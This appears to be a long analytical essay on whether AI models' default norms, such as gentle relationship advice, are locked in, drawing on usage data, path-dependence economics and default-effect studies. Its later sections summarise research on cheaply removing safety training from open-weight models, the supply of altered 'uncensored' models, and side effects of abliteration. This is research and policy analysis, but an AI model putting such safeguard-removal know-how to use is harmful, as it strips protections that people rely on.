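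Most people who tried a given model soon stopped using it, except for a few early groups. About 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a far higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these models were the first to solve some problem, and that their users then built systems around them and had little reason to move. That would be a switching cost, though early users may just have been keener than later ones. Some people also left DeepSeek's models and came back after a month or more, which Aubakirova and colleagues think happened because they had tried the alternatives. If so, they were comparing their options much as Arthur's adopters do.

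Developers can change models without changing vendors. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked at daily OpenRouter use from January to April 2025 and found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of competing models hardly changed. Developers had moved quickly to the same company's next model. Counting every change of model as a change of vendor will therefore exaggerate how often developers leave a vendor's norms.

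Fradkin also describes the puzzle of why developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude cost $3 per million tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini, and scored 60.4% on a coding test where Gemini scored 72.9%. Developers may have valued something that the test missed, trusted the brand, or used coding tools that suited Claude better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also been available for only a few weeks, initially with limits on its use. If Claude really was nicer to work with, developers' loyalty to it was a preference, even though it looks like inertia from outside.

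The evidence on price is also mixed. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower than others were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. But cheaper models are often worse, which would make developers seem less responsive to price than they are. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service as well as OpenRouter, and their preliminary estimate is that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly over 10%.

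The same paper has the best evidence on individual firms. A growing share of firms use more than one model, but most still concentrate their use on one. Demirer and colleagues think firms are experimenting with several models before settling on one. They also found that the leading models change often, so the one firms settle on evidently differs from year to year. Many firms still use closed models even though comparable open-weight models cost about 90% less.

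### From 80% to 23%

Closed-weight models handled roughly 80% of tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to research cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled only 23%.

The fall in the American laboratories' share of traffic does not by itself refute the claim that most deployers keep the default. Although most of the traffic went elsewhere within about a year, use of these laboratories' models kept rising in absolute terms. Suppose that they handled 80 units out of 100 in 2025 and 100 units out of 435 in 2026. Their share would fall from 80% to 23% without any developer leaving if all the growth came from new customers or new kinds of work. The two reported shares also aren't fully comparable, because the first includes closed models from every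 company and the second only those from four.

Counting tokens also gives great weight to cheap, high-volume jobs. In the 2025 data, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, closed models with 23% of the tokens would account for about 71% of the spending, counting all the remaining traffic as open. A few large applications can also shift the totals. In Fradkin's data for one week of April 2025, two coding tools used almost four-fifths of the tokens consumed by the ten biggest public apps.

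OpenRouter is also where we would least expect defaults to matter. Its customers select a model for each request and presumably signed up because they wanted to choose. Fradkin warns that its traffic comes disproportionately from programming and from apps in which people talk to invented characters, and that it excludes ChatGPT and other vendors' own apps. The fall to 23% is good evidence that developers will use other vendors' models in large numbers when switching is easy, but we can't infer from it what a bank does after signing a contract with one supplier, or what that bank's customers would choose.

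Switching vendors does not necessarily change the norms users encounter. A developer who moves from a closed American model to an open Chinese one to save money gets the new vendor's defaults. On relationship advice the difference may be slight, because van Nuenen found the same caution in models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Even if the American laboratories lost all their traffic, users could still be told that their feelings are valid.

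Role-play may be a partial exception. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models. Refusals are especially irritating in the middle of a story, so some of these users may have chosen DeepSeek for its norms. But its models are also cheap, which matters for a hobby that uses many tokens, and Aubakirova and colleagues emphasise cost.

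### Deployers' safety settings

There seems to be no public data on how often deployers keep a vendor's model but change its norms through standing instructions or safety settings. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of requests, which would include a deployer's instructions. Staufer and colleagues recorded what products offer but not how customers use them.

Their findings do show that deployers have such decisions to make. Platforms for building agents, including those of Salesforce and Zapier, generally supply guardrails as optional modules, and seven of the 13 business products are described as letting customers set up their own. By default, HubSpot's agents need a person's approval before they act, but customers can turn this requirement off. Outsiders don't know how many do, although HubSpot must have that information.

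A deployer who keeps the default settings has a safeguard on HubSpot's platform but may have none on a platform where guardrails are optional. So even if we knew that nearly all deployers keep the default, we couldn't conclude that inertia spreads the cautious norm without knowing each platform's defaults.

### The supply of altered open-weight models

Anyone who wants a model with fewer refusals can also download one that someone else has altered. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says a keyword search of Hugging Face finds about 7,000 models explicitly tuned to lack safeguards. Other researchers have counted more, using different methods.

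Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, also searched by keyword, but his list included "roleplay", so his total may include some models that still have their safety training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified altered models among more than 700,000 language models on the site. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, had GPT-5 sort the results of a broad search and discarded 30% as false hits, but no person checked the sorting.

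| Count | Entries found | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Casper, November 2025 | About 7,000 | Not counted |
| Sokhansanj, September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million in total |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, August 2025 | 11,598 | 15,461 on average, so about 179 million in total |
| 10a Labs, to March 2026 | 12,360 | Not counted |

Most of these entries are probably copies. Of the 12,360 that 10a Labs found, only 3,471 were original altered models. Another 8,164 were compressed versions of existing models, which other people had repackaged to run on ordinary computers, and the rest were blends of several models or sets of training data. There is therefore less variety than the number of entries suggests. But the copies make the supply secure, because when one account disappears, they remain in others.

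The supply of altered models is also growing faster. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when new software made altering models much easier. Yet the 8,608 entries Sokhansanj counted were still only about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face.

### How much people use them

The 8,608 entries for altered models had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single small, unaltered model from Alibaba.

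Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model. Sokhansanj explains that a program may download the same file each time it starts on a new rented computer, so one developer can generate thousands of downloads. Someone else may download a model once and use it every day, or never open it. A company may download one copy and serve it to many customers. Nobody can convert 43 million downloads into a number of users, or even a reliable upper limit.

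The totals are unreliable. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found about a third more models than Sokhansanj, but its average implies four times as many total downloads. This may be partly because downloads are so concentrated in a few models. The tenth most popular model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten together had at least about 26 million. Researchers who disagree about whether a handful of popular models count as altered could easily get totals that differ by tens of millions. Sokhansanj also had no download figures for 837 of his entries.

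Other signs suggest that use is small. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 available on OpenRouter, where deployers can use models without owning hardware. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects on GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. Other programmers had bookmarked these projects about 11,600 times, an average of seven times each. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and the researchers classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious.

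These counts leave out altered models on private computers whose owners tell nobody about them, which is where such models are most likely to be. They also miss much of what commercial services do with altered models, and 10a Labs did not search the main Chinese platforms. Actual use could be several times higher than the public traces suggest and still be tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who open a vendor's app every week. The critic from the opening exchange is very likely right about this.

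The GitHub projects grew from about 30 new ones a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began around the middle of 2025, months before the number of altered models jumped, and coincided with improvements in the software that installs them. 10a Labs concludes that use follows ease of access rather than supply. The timing is modest evidence, but the conclusion is consistent with some people wanting a different model and not going to much trouble to get one.

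The small number of users still doesn't show how many people are content with vendors' norms, because the people who alter these models mainly remove refusals. The woman who asks about her boyfriend was not refused, and a model that never refuses might give her the same gentle reply. If she wanted blunter advice, she would do better to ask her current model for it, and nobody has published how many people do that.

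## When keeping the default is a choice and when it is lock-in

The woman who asks about her boyfriend can get a blunter answer by typing one more sentence. If she doesn't, the objector from the opening exchange can now argue that she must like the gentle norm, since leaving it would take almost no effort, and that the millions of other people who stay must like it too. On this argument, the norm is popular rather than locked in.

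The objector now disputes only the last part of the default claim, that most use would have gone elsewhere under a different default. Economists call the inference from what people choose to what they want "revealed preference". This inference is a sensible place to start, because otherwise critics could claim to know what users want better than the users do. People also speak up when they care enough, as GPT-4o's fans did.

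### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis make the economic version of the objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that early events can determine later outcomes, but deny that this is usually a failure. They divide path dependence into three degrees, according to whether the outcome is worse than an alternative and whether anyone could have avoided it. The last column of the table below applies each degree to the gentle norm.

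| Degree | Meaning | How it could apply to gentle advice |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice shapes later ones, but the outcome is as good as any other | Gentle and blunt advice serve people equally well, and vendors happened to start with gentle |
| Second | The outcome proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known | Vendors chose gentleness on the best evidence they had, and years later a study finds that it kept people in bad relationships |
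| Third | The outcome is worse, and someone knew of a feasible way to avoid or correct it | A vendor has records showing that its users would do better with blunter advice, but keeps the gentle default because people use the app more |

The same number of people could keep the default in all three rows, so we can't tell from usage figures which row a case belongs in. Nor can we tell from the mixed ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected for a more challenging adviser. A case may also change rows over time. If the study described in the second row appeared, correcting the norm was worthwhile, and a vendor still kept it, the case would move to the third row.

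Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third degree is a market failure and that it is rare, because a known and correctable loss is also an opportunity for profit. They imagine firms choosing between two towns, with numbers from Arthur's example, where A attracts the first adopters but B would eventually be better. If one person owned all the land in each town and expected 100 firms, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract them and B's owner up to 1,750. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, which is the total for 110 firms.) B's owner could therefore outbid A's and recover the money from later rents.

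Their historical case is the video recorder, where an early lead was not enough to save a product that lacked something buyers wanted. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

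This argument has some force for AI norms, since a vendor that found unmet demand for blunt advice could supply it without building a factory. But the profit motive is better at correcting faults that customers can see. RCA could advertise "four hours", and buyers understood the benefit before they paid. The effects of relationship advice may take months to appear, long after users have rated it.

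Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that the third degree is rare, the default claim can still be true. In the first degree, people may be content with an outcome that resulted from an early event. Drivers who keep to the right have no complaint, but they would be driving on the left if their country had started that way. The objector therefore needs to show not only that people are content with the gentle norm, but that they like it enough that they would have looked for it if the default had been blunt.

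### Why the third degree is so rare

Such cases are rare partly because of how Liebowitz and Margolis define them. They include the cost of organising a change in the cost of the change. If getting everyone to move would cost more than the move is worth, they conclude that the better outcome wasn't feasible and that nothing has failed. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objects that this leaves only cases where people refuse a gain that would remain after paying every cost of getting it. Rational people seldom do that, so such cases will be "as scarce as hens' teeth". Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a largely sympathetic review, acknowledges that this reasoning appears to imply that whatever exists is efficient, though he rejects that reading.

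David adds that people might have avoided the cost of escape by acting earlier. Suppose the dating companies would gain $10 million by all moving to blunter advice. Agreeing on the move would have cost them $1 million in 2024 but would cost $12 million now, so they do better to keep their current advice. David would still want economists to ask how they got there. He is a little unfair to his opponents, whose definition also covers improvements that were feasible only in the past, if someone knew about them at the time. The disagreement therefore depends largely on who knew about the improvements and when.

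Lewin assumes that if a policymaker knows about a better outcome, the people in the market know about it too. That is doubtful for AI norms, because a vendor can see how millions of people respond to its advice, while its users see only their own conversations and regulators see hardly anything. The vendor is therefore best placed to discover that a norm is a mistake, but it may also profit from that norm.

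David also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis borrow their test of whether a loss is correctable from the economist Oliver Williamson, but leave out his distinction between private and public remedies. A rule that protected the dating companies would be a public remedy. Liebowitz and Margolis would reasonably ask whether its benefits exceed its costs, including administrative costs, and a critic who wants such a rule should try to answer that question.

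### What staying reveals

A person who keeps a default may not have compared it with any alternative. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) work out what choices influenced by a default can still tell us. In their hypothetical example, 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data under an opt-in policy, and 65% do under an opt-out policy.

Suppose that similar customers face each policy and that making an option the default never makes people less likely to choose it. Then the 40% who opt in when privacy is the default want to share their data, and the 35% who opt out when sharing is the default want privacy. The remaining 25% accept whatever the company has preselected, so we can't tell from their choices which option they prefer. Between 40% and 65% of customers must therefore want to share their data, and we need to observe both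 policies to find both ends of that range.

With AI advice, we have mostly observed how people behave under one default, which is gentle. People who ask for blunter advice show that they prefer it. Everyone else may want gentleness or may accept whatever appears, and the objector can't separate these groups by counting everyone who keeps the default. Asking for blunter advice takes only one sentence, but a person has to think of asking. So we can't conclude from people keeping the default that they prefer it, or that they are unhappy with it.

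Goldin and Reck assume that anyone who would choose the same option under either default really prefers it, but they note that this fails for people whose mistaken beliefs lead them to the same choice both times. For example, someone who expects a blunt model to be cruel might reject it on a choice screen, and might also switch it off without reading its answers if it were the default. Such mistakes were common in the search experiment, but nobody knows how common they are among people who ask AI models for advice.

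### People who never chose the norm

The objector's argument also assumes that the person who receives the advice chose the model that gives it. When someone uses the advice feature in a dating app, the company chose the model. She chose the app, perhaps because of the people she can meet there. If she stays, that shows at most that the app as a whole is better for her than leaving.

The objector can answer that companies compete for customers, so they have a reason to offer advice that customers like. This answer works where people notice the advice and would leave because of it, but it works badly for an employee whose employer has bought one assistant for everyone. The point about deployers is therefore strong for users who cannot choose their assistant, but it does not apply to people who open a vendor's own app.

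A norm can also affect people who don't use the product. If the gentle reply persuades the woman to stay, her boyfriend and perhaps her children live with the result, and we can't infer from her contentment that they are content.

An experiment on social media shows how much people's individual choices can differ from what they want collectively. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some of the offers were real, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

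| Average valuation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users required to quit while others stayed | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users required when others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for all participants on campus to quit, including themselves | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

The third row suggests that, on average, the students would rather be rid of TikTok, although the first row alone would suggest they were glad it existed. The size of the effect depends on how the question is asked. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app in the payment exercise, but only 33% said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it. Bursztyn and colleagues also caution that college students don't represent all users.

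Students who kept using apps they wanted gone said they did so mainly for fear of missing out. That reason hardly applies to the woman, who misses nothing when other people read gentle advice. The experiment is therefore a poor model of her situation, but it does show that when other people's use of a product affects someone, her willingness to pay for it doesn't reveal whether she is glad it exists. Harm to outsiders may be a good reason to regulate a norm, but it isn't evidence that users stay with the norm because it is the default.

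The dating companies are a better match, because each one's legal risk depends on what the others do. David describes people in this position as content to carry on, though they would be happier doing something else if everyone else did too. Liebowitz and Margolis agree that this could be a third-degree case if a feasible arrangement would make everyone better off. But their general argument implies that someone, such as an insurer or a trade association, would usually profit from organising the move.

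Researchers could look for this trap by adapting the social media experiment. They would ask each company how much it would need to be paid to offer blunt advice alone, and how much it would pay for all its competitors to switch at the same time. A company is stuck if it would demand a large payment to switch alone but would pay for everyone to switch together. If it would demand payment in both cases, it prefers the gentle norm.

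### Control over a norm and persistence of the norm

So far the question has been whether users stay with a vendor's default. A critic who calls a norm locked in may also mean that its content will not change, which is a separate prediction.

On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Users could still pick another style in the settings menu, but those who had never done so got the new personality automatically. Their inertia let OpenAI replace the old norm for all of them at once, whereas people who had chosen their own style could keep that style.

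Sticky defaults therefore give a vendor control over a norm, but they don't keep the norm from changing. In January, the norm changed and users stayed. Users who switch to another vendor's equally cautious model will find much the same norm there.

OpenAI announced at least four more changes to the conversational style of its default models by the end of May. In February it made GPT-5.2 Instant more "measured and grounded in tone" and its answers to people seeking advice clearer. In March it said that GPT-5.3 Instant used fewer unnecessary caveats, and later that the model used fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant more natural in everyday conversation.

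These announcements show that a vendor can revise its defaults often, but a model's tone can change without changing the substance of its advice, so the gentle norm could persist through many such revisions. The announcements include no promise that the model will tell more people to leave their partners, and no measurements of how much its advice changed.

A vendor can also prevent users from changing a norm while remaining free to change it itself. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on supporting people's ties with the wider world to the hard rules in its rulebook. Users and deployers can't opt out of the section, but OpenAI can rewrite it at any time. The section's examples include relationship advice, but it discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, so it doesn't settle whether a model may say "leave him".

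The content of a norm lasts only if vendors keep it. Lawyers, a shared automated judge or a loyal group of users might stop them from changing it, or they may keep wanting the same thing. Evidence that users rarely change their settings gives a critic good grounds for saying that a few companies decide what most people read. But to claim that people will still be reading gentle advice in 2036, the critic also needs evidence that the companies will keep it as the default.

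### A test for one norm

A vendor could adapt the search experiment to test whether the default claim holds for gentle relationship advice. Vendors already run broadly similar trials. OpenAI, for example, says it adjusts how long its reasoning models think by default based on "ongoing experiments".

The blunt adviser should be the same model as the gentle one with different standing instructions, so that the two differ in manner but not in ability. Independent raters should first check that it is blunt without being contemptuous. For every participant, the model should handle conversations about violence or self-harm in its usual way. The vendor would recruit people who regularly ask for personal advice and tell them only that the study concerns how they use the app and that their settings may change. It would then randomly assign them to a control group, which keeps the gentle default, or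 to one of three other groups.

The forced-choice group sees a short description of each manner, in random order and with neither preselected, and must pick one. The paid-trial group is offered $10 to use the blunt adviser for two weeks, and then makes the same choice without pay. The changed-default group finds the blunt adviser already switched on, with a notice explaining how to switch back.

The vendor should leave the changed-default group alone for three months and then make a random half of its members choose. Unlike the groups that Allcott and colleagues compared, the two halves would have had the same experience until then, so any gap between them would come from being made to choose. Four hundred people in each half would be enough to detect a gap of about ten percentage points.

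| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Few people pick blunt advice in either choice, and most of the changed-default group switch back unprompted | Content users |
| Many people pick blunt advice as soon as they have to choose | Inattention, or the nuisance of finding the setting |
| Few people pick it untried, but many keep it after the paid trial | Mistaken beliefs, or a habit formed during the trial |
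| Many in the changed-default group keep blunt advice until someone makes them choose, then return to gentle | Inattention |

Mistaken belief and habit are hard to separate, but it would help to ask people before and after the trial how harsh they think the blunt adviser is. People who had misjudged it should change their answer, while those who only got used to it may not.

The results could also show that both sides are right. Suppose 5% pick blunt advice when forced to choose and 35% keep it after the paid trial. In the changed-default group, 60% still have blunt advice after three months, but only 35% of those who must choose want to keep it. The default claim would then be true of these users, and the critic would be right about why the norm is popular, because most of them would be getting blunt advice if the vendor had made it the default. The objector would also be right that most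 users are content, because about two-thirds of the people who had tried both would choose gentle advice, which today's default already gives them.

The default claim would be refuted only if, after three months, most of the advice given to the changed-default group were gentle again without prompting. The vendor should count conversations as well as people, since the claim is about use, and should follow up with those who left for another company's app. If 70% of the advice were gentle again, the norm would have its majority because of what people want, even if everyone who still had the blunt adviser had just forgotten to turn it off.

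## What cheap removal of safety training refutes

The objector has another argument, which seems to need no experiment on users. It starts from the well-established finding that people with a model's weights and some technical skill can undo much of its safety training for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. In an early experiment that Toh and Jain (2026) cite in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

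The finding still stands. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) repeats the judgement of Bengio and colleagues that safeguards designed to resist tampering are promising but hard to make robust. It adds that anyone with the weights can trivially disable separate safeguards, such as a second model that screens requests. People can also weaken safety training by accident. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite a study in which small, seemingly harmless changes to a model did this, and standard tests often failed to detect it.

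### The argument, premise by premise

The objector reasons as follows.

1. People can cheaply remove the safety training from an open-weight model.
2. So people can build systems without the norm.
3. So the norm is not locked in.

The step from 1 to 2 assumes that safety training produced the norm and that the altered model still works well enough to use. Both assumptions are often true. Whether 3 follows from 2 depends on what "locked in" means.

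If it refers to the impossibility claim, 3 does follow, because anyone in the stated group who builds an alternative for $200 is a counterexample.

If "locked in" refers to the default claim, 3 doesn't follow. Cheap removal supports the part of that claim that says usable alternatives exist, but it isn't evidence of how many people keep the default or why. The objector is like Google when it points out that competing search engines are a click away. This is true, but people who think Google benefits from being the default already accept it.

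Cheap removal therefore helps the critic who claims that most people keep the default, because that claim requires an alternative to exist. If nobody could build a blunt adviser, the woman who asks about her boyfriend would get gentle advice because there was no other kind, not because she kept the default. Cheap removal is one way to provide an alternative, and a competitor's model or a settings menu would work just as well.

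It also follows that a critic can't claim both that a group is unable to build an alternative to a norm and that most people keep the default when an alternative is available, at least if that group includes everyone who might supply one. A critic who responds to a working alternative by saying that nobody uses it should first admit they were wrong that none could be built.

### How far the refutation reaches

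The finding refutes the impossibility claim only for models whose weights are public. Outsiders have sometimes removed a closed-weight model's safety training too, and Toh and Jain cite a case where researchers did this through the vendor's own service for customising models. But they note that the vendor can detect such an attempt and revoke access. An alternative built this way is therefore available only until the vendor revokes access.

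The refutation also depends on present safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes early proposals to encrypt a model's parameters so that people could run or modify it only after authorised decryption. Nobody has yet shown that this works for models as large as the leading ones. If it worked, people could download a model but not change its norms, and the impossibility claim might become true again for models released in that form.

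The $200 covers only computing, so the experiment doesn't show what someone without the necessary skill could do. Such a person can download a copy that someone else has altered, which takes much less knowledge. But hosting sites can remove these copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though not to determined ones.

A downloaded copy may also behave differently from the model its builder tested. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government considers sensitive. The full model answered them, but refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions returned in a compressed version. Most of the altered models that 10a Labs counted were compressed copies, so this could affect many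 people who use them, although one case doesn't tell us how often it happens.

The remaining limit matters most for the gentle norm. People who remove safety training usually want to stop a model from refusing, but many of its norms have little to do with refusal.

### What remains when the refusals are gone

In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested two open-weight models, one from the Chinese Qwen family and one called Bolt from the American company NVIDIA, along with copies that other people had altered to stop them refusing. Ko asked all four about Taiwan's status and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown in English, in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the simplified characters used in mainland China.

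After the alteration, Qwen stopped refusing entirely, as the alteration's maker intended, but it still usually agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China.

| | Original Qwen | Altered Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in 27 answers about 1989 | 23 | 0 |
| Agrees that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, traditional characters | 92% | 77% |
| The same, simplified characters | 100% | 98% |
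| The same, English | 90% | 80% |

Qwen's opinions moved somewhat. Ko scored each model across 16 pairs of statements about sovereignty, on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taiwan's). The original scored between −0.36 and −0.07, depending on the script, and the altered copy between −0.15 and +0.20. But the altered copy still sometimes used the official Chinese name for the events of 1989, "political turmoil", as if it were the ordinary term.

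Bolt rarely refused even before the alteration, which mainly made it more likely to agree. In traditional characters, the chance that it would say Taiwan is a country rose from 22% to 51%, and the chance that it would say Taiwan is part of the People's Republic rose from 42% to 60%.

Bolt could also avoid a question without refusing it. When Ko asked in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, eight of the 12 answers from the original and the altered copy contained only a statement that NVIDIA researchers had trained the model. This evasion remained after the alteration, presumably because the model had learned it as a stock answer rather than as a refusal.

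Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has an obvious interest in the subject. He also tested only two pairs of models, all heavily compressed to run on one graphics card. The wording of the questions matters too. When he called the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the altered Qwen's agreement with Beijing's claim fell to 33% in traditional characters and 9% in English, though it was still 80% in simplified characters. So we shouldn't treat the figures in the table as a fixed measure of what the model "believes", but they do show that a model can stop refusing to discuss a subject and still give much the same answer about it.

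Removing refusals can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, a draft by an independent researcher, Fafuła (2026) had two models and their altered copies predict whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall over 18 successive weeks. The original models never refused this task. The altered copies were no better at predicting the market, but they predicted a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 7.4 points for Qwen.

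Fafuła also asked the models to admit the weaknesses in each of their decisions, then counted words expressing doubt or uncertainty. In the altered models, these fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. But both altered models used more words such as "although" and "but", so they may not have hedged less overall. Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly, while Qwen's rose. Fafuła chose the final list of doubt words after collecting most of the data. The same person had altered both models, so another alteration might have different side effects. A person who removes refusals doesn't get to choose what else changes, and a more optimistic adviser might be quicker to tell the woman that she and her boyfriend can work things out.

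*The Alignment Veto* gives some idea of how often refusal is the obstacle. It compared models' answers with surveys of people in 16 countries, mostly Arab, and sorted 29 sensitive questions by what went wrong. On 11 of them, the models often refused but were fairly accurate about local opinion when they did answer. Suppressing refusal could help on these questions, because in a separate test it produced the answer the model was already inclined to give. On nine others, mostly about equality between men and women, the models answered readily but their answers differed from local opinion. Those questions had no refusal to suppress, and the paper predicts that only training on new material would change the answers. The models did reasonably well on the remaining nine.

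The gentle norm resembles the questions about equality. The model didn't refuse to answer the woman, so removing its refusals wouldn't obviously change its answer. The objector's first step therefore works well for a norm such as "don't discuss this subject" but poorly for one such as "suggest an open conversation before a break-up". Refuting the impossibility claim for the second kind of norm requires building a model that follows a different norm.

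### Building a different norm

People can do this too, which helps the objector's case. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when models acquire their opinions during post-training. They trained small Llama and Qwen models, with three to eight billion parameters, on two public collections of example replies. During training, they repeatedly asked the models 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion and recorded whether the replies supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

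The example replies largely determined the models' positions, and did so early in training. One collection came from real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Training on it raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on the other collection, which consisted of artificial exercises in following instructions, raised the same model's share of neutral replies by one point and its share of supportive replies by 15.

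The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse replies, usually changed the model's positions little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the replies in a typical pair express almost the same values, so the model learns little about values from comparing them. When they made pairs that clearly differed in values, this stage changed the model's positions too.

These results, like those of Kumar and colleagues on reassurance, suggest that the main work in giving a model a new norm is finding or writing replies that follow it. Someone who collects replies from existing models will tend to reproduce those models' norms, as happened with GPT-3.5's neutrality. The replies also have to be good, as Kumar and colleagues' contemptuous imitations of Reddit showed. Their better-made challenging adviser is direct evidence against the claim that no alternative can be built for relationship advice,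 and it is stronger evidence than any number of models that have merely stopped refusing.

Some norms can be instilled without training. Ko gave the altered Qwen four sentences of standing instructions, saying that its user was in Taiwan and setting out Taiwan's position. Its score rose to between 0.93 and 0.97 in all three scripts. Ko points out that the instructions contained the facts he was asking about, so the test shows only that the model follows its instructions. He suspects that instructions asserting the opposite would have worked equally well. That flexibility is useful to a deployer who wants a particular norm. But answers to yes-or-no questions are easier to control than a long conversation about a relationship. Van Nuenen's instruction to imitate a blunt forum only partly worked.

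### Models that began with other norms

Several governments and universities have gone further and trained models around their own norms. A Swiss team trained Apertus from scratch and published its weights, data and methods. According to *Apertus* (2025), the team wrote a charter of 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, and used it to shape the model's answers on controversial subjects. Apertus is also good enough for many uses. Before post-training, its larger version averaged 67.5% on tests of general language understanding, compared with 67.3% for a Llama model of the same size and 69.8% for a slightly larger Qwen.

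This refutes the impossibility claim for a well-funded national project, though not for a hobbyist. It is less clear how different the resulting norms are. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and among those who took a side on each article, an average of 97.3% agreed with it. Principles that popular may be popular in most countries, and the team didn't ask people to choose between the Swiss charter and another vendor's rules. Under one article the model must refuse harmful requests. Under another it must support "human independence in decision-making", which seems similar to OpenAI's reason for not telling people whether to leave a boyfriend. The woman might therefore get equally gentle advice from the Swiss model.

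Apertus's training also relied partly on other developers' models. A Qwen model scored Apertus's answers on controversial subjects against the charter, and a grader built on Llama scored the rest. Although the Swiss team chose the principles, Qwen's scores may have passed some of Qwen's own norms on to Apertus.

The Gulf states have built models around Islamic and Arab culture. In August 2025 HUMAIN (2025), a company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced a web and phone chatbot that it described as "Fluent in Islamic Culture, Values and Heritage". The chatbot runs on a model called ALLaM, and the company claims, as quoted in The New Arab, that the training data were in "deep alignment" with Islamic and Middle Eastern culture. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Saudi developers trained some ALLaM models from scratch and started others from Meta's Llama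 2.

*The Alignment Veto*, an independent study, calculated how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. A small version of ALLaM had the largest gap, 37.6 percentage points, while GPT-5 had almost none, so a national model does not necessarily refuse less than an American one. The Saudi developers may have wanted a model that avoids these subjects, in which case the refusals are part of the alternative norm, or the model may have learned to refuse from foreign training material. The chatbot uses a larger version, which may behave differently.

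Qatar took a cheaper route. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes how a small national team continued training Google's open-weight Gemma on about 120 billion tokens of selected text, whereas leading developers use many trillions. The team then added a separate system that bases answers about Islam on authoritative Arabic sources. Fanar shows that a modest budget is enough to build an alternative if a large company has already published a good model. The team plans to train its next model from scratch, partly to escape the constraints of starting from someone else's.

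A vendor can also let the public help write the norms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained one model on principles drawn up with public input and another on the company's own. The model trained on the public principles performed equally well or better. Because Anthropic ran the experiment, it doesn't show what outsiders can build, but it counts against the idea that a model must become less capable if someone else chooses its norms.

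The most unusual alternatives come from historians and computer scientists. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about seven billion parameters only on text written before 1913. They also restricted the example replies in its later training to words found in historical documents. They didn't measure its norms, but such a model seems very unlikely to tell the woman her feelings are valid.

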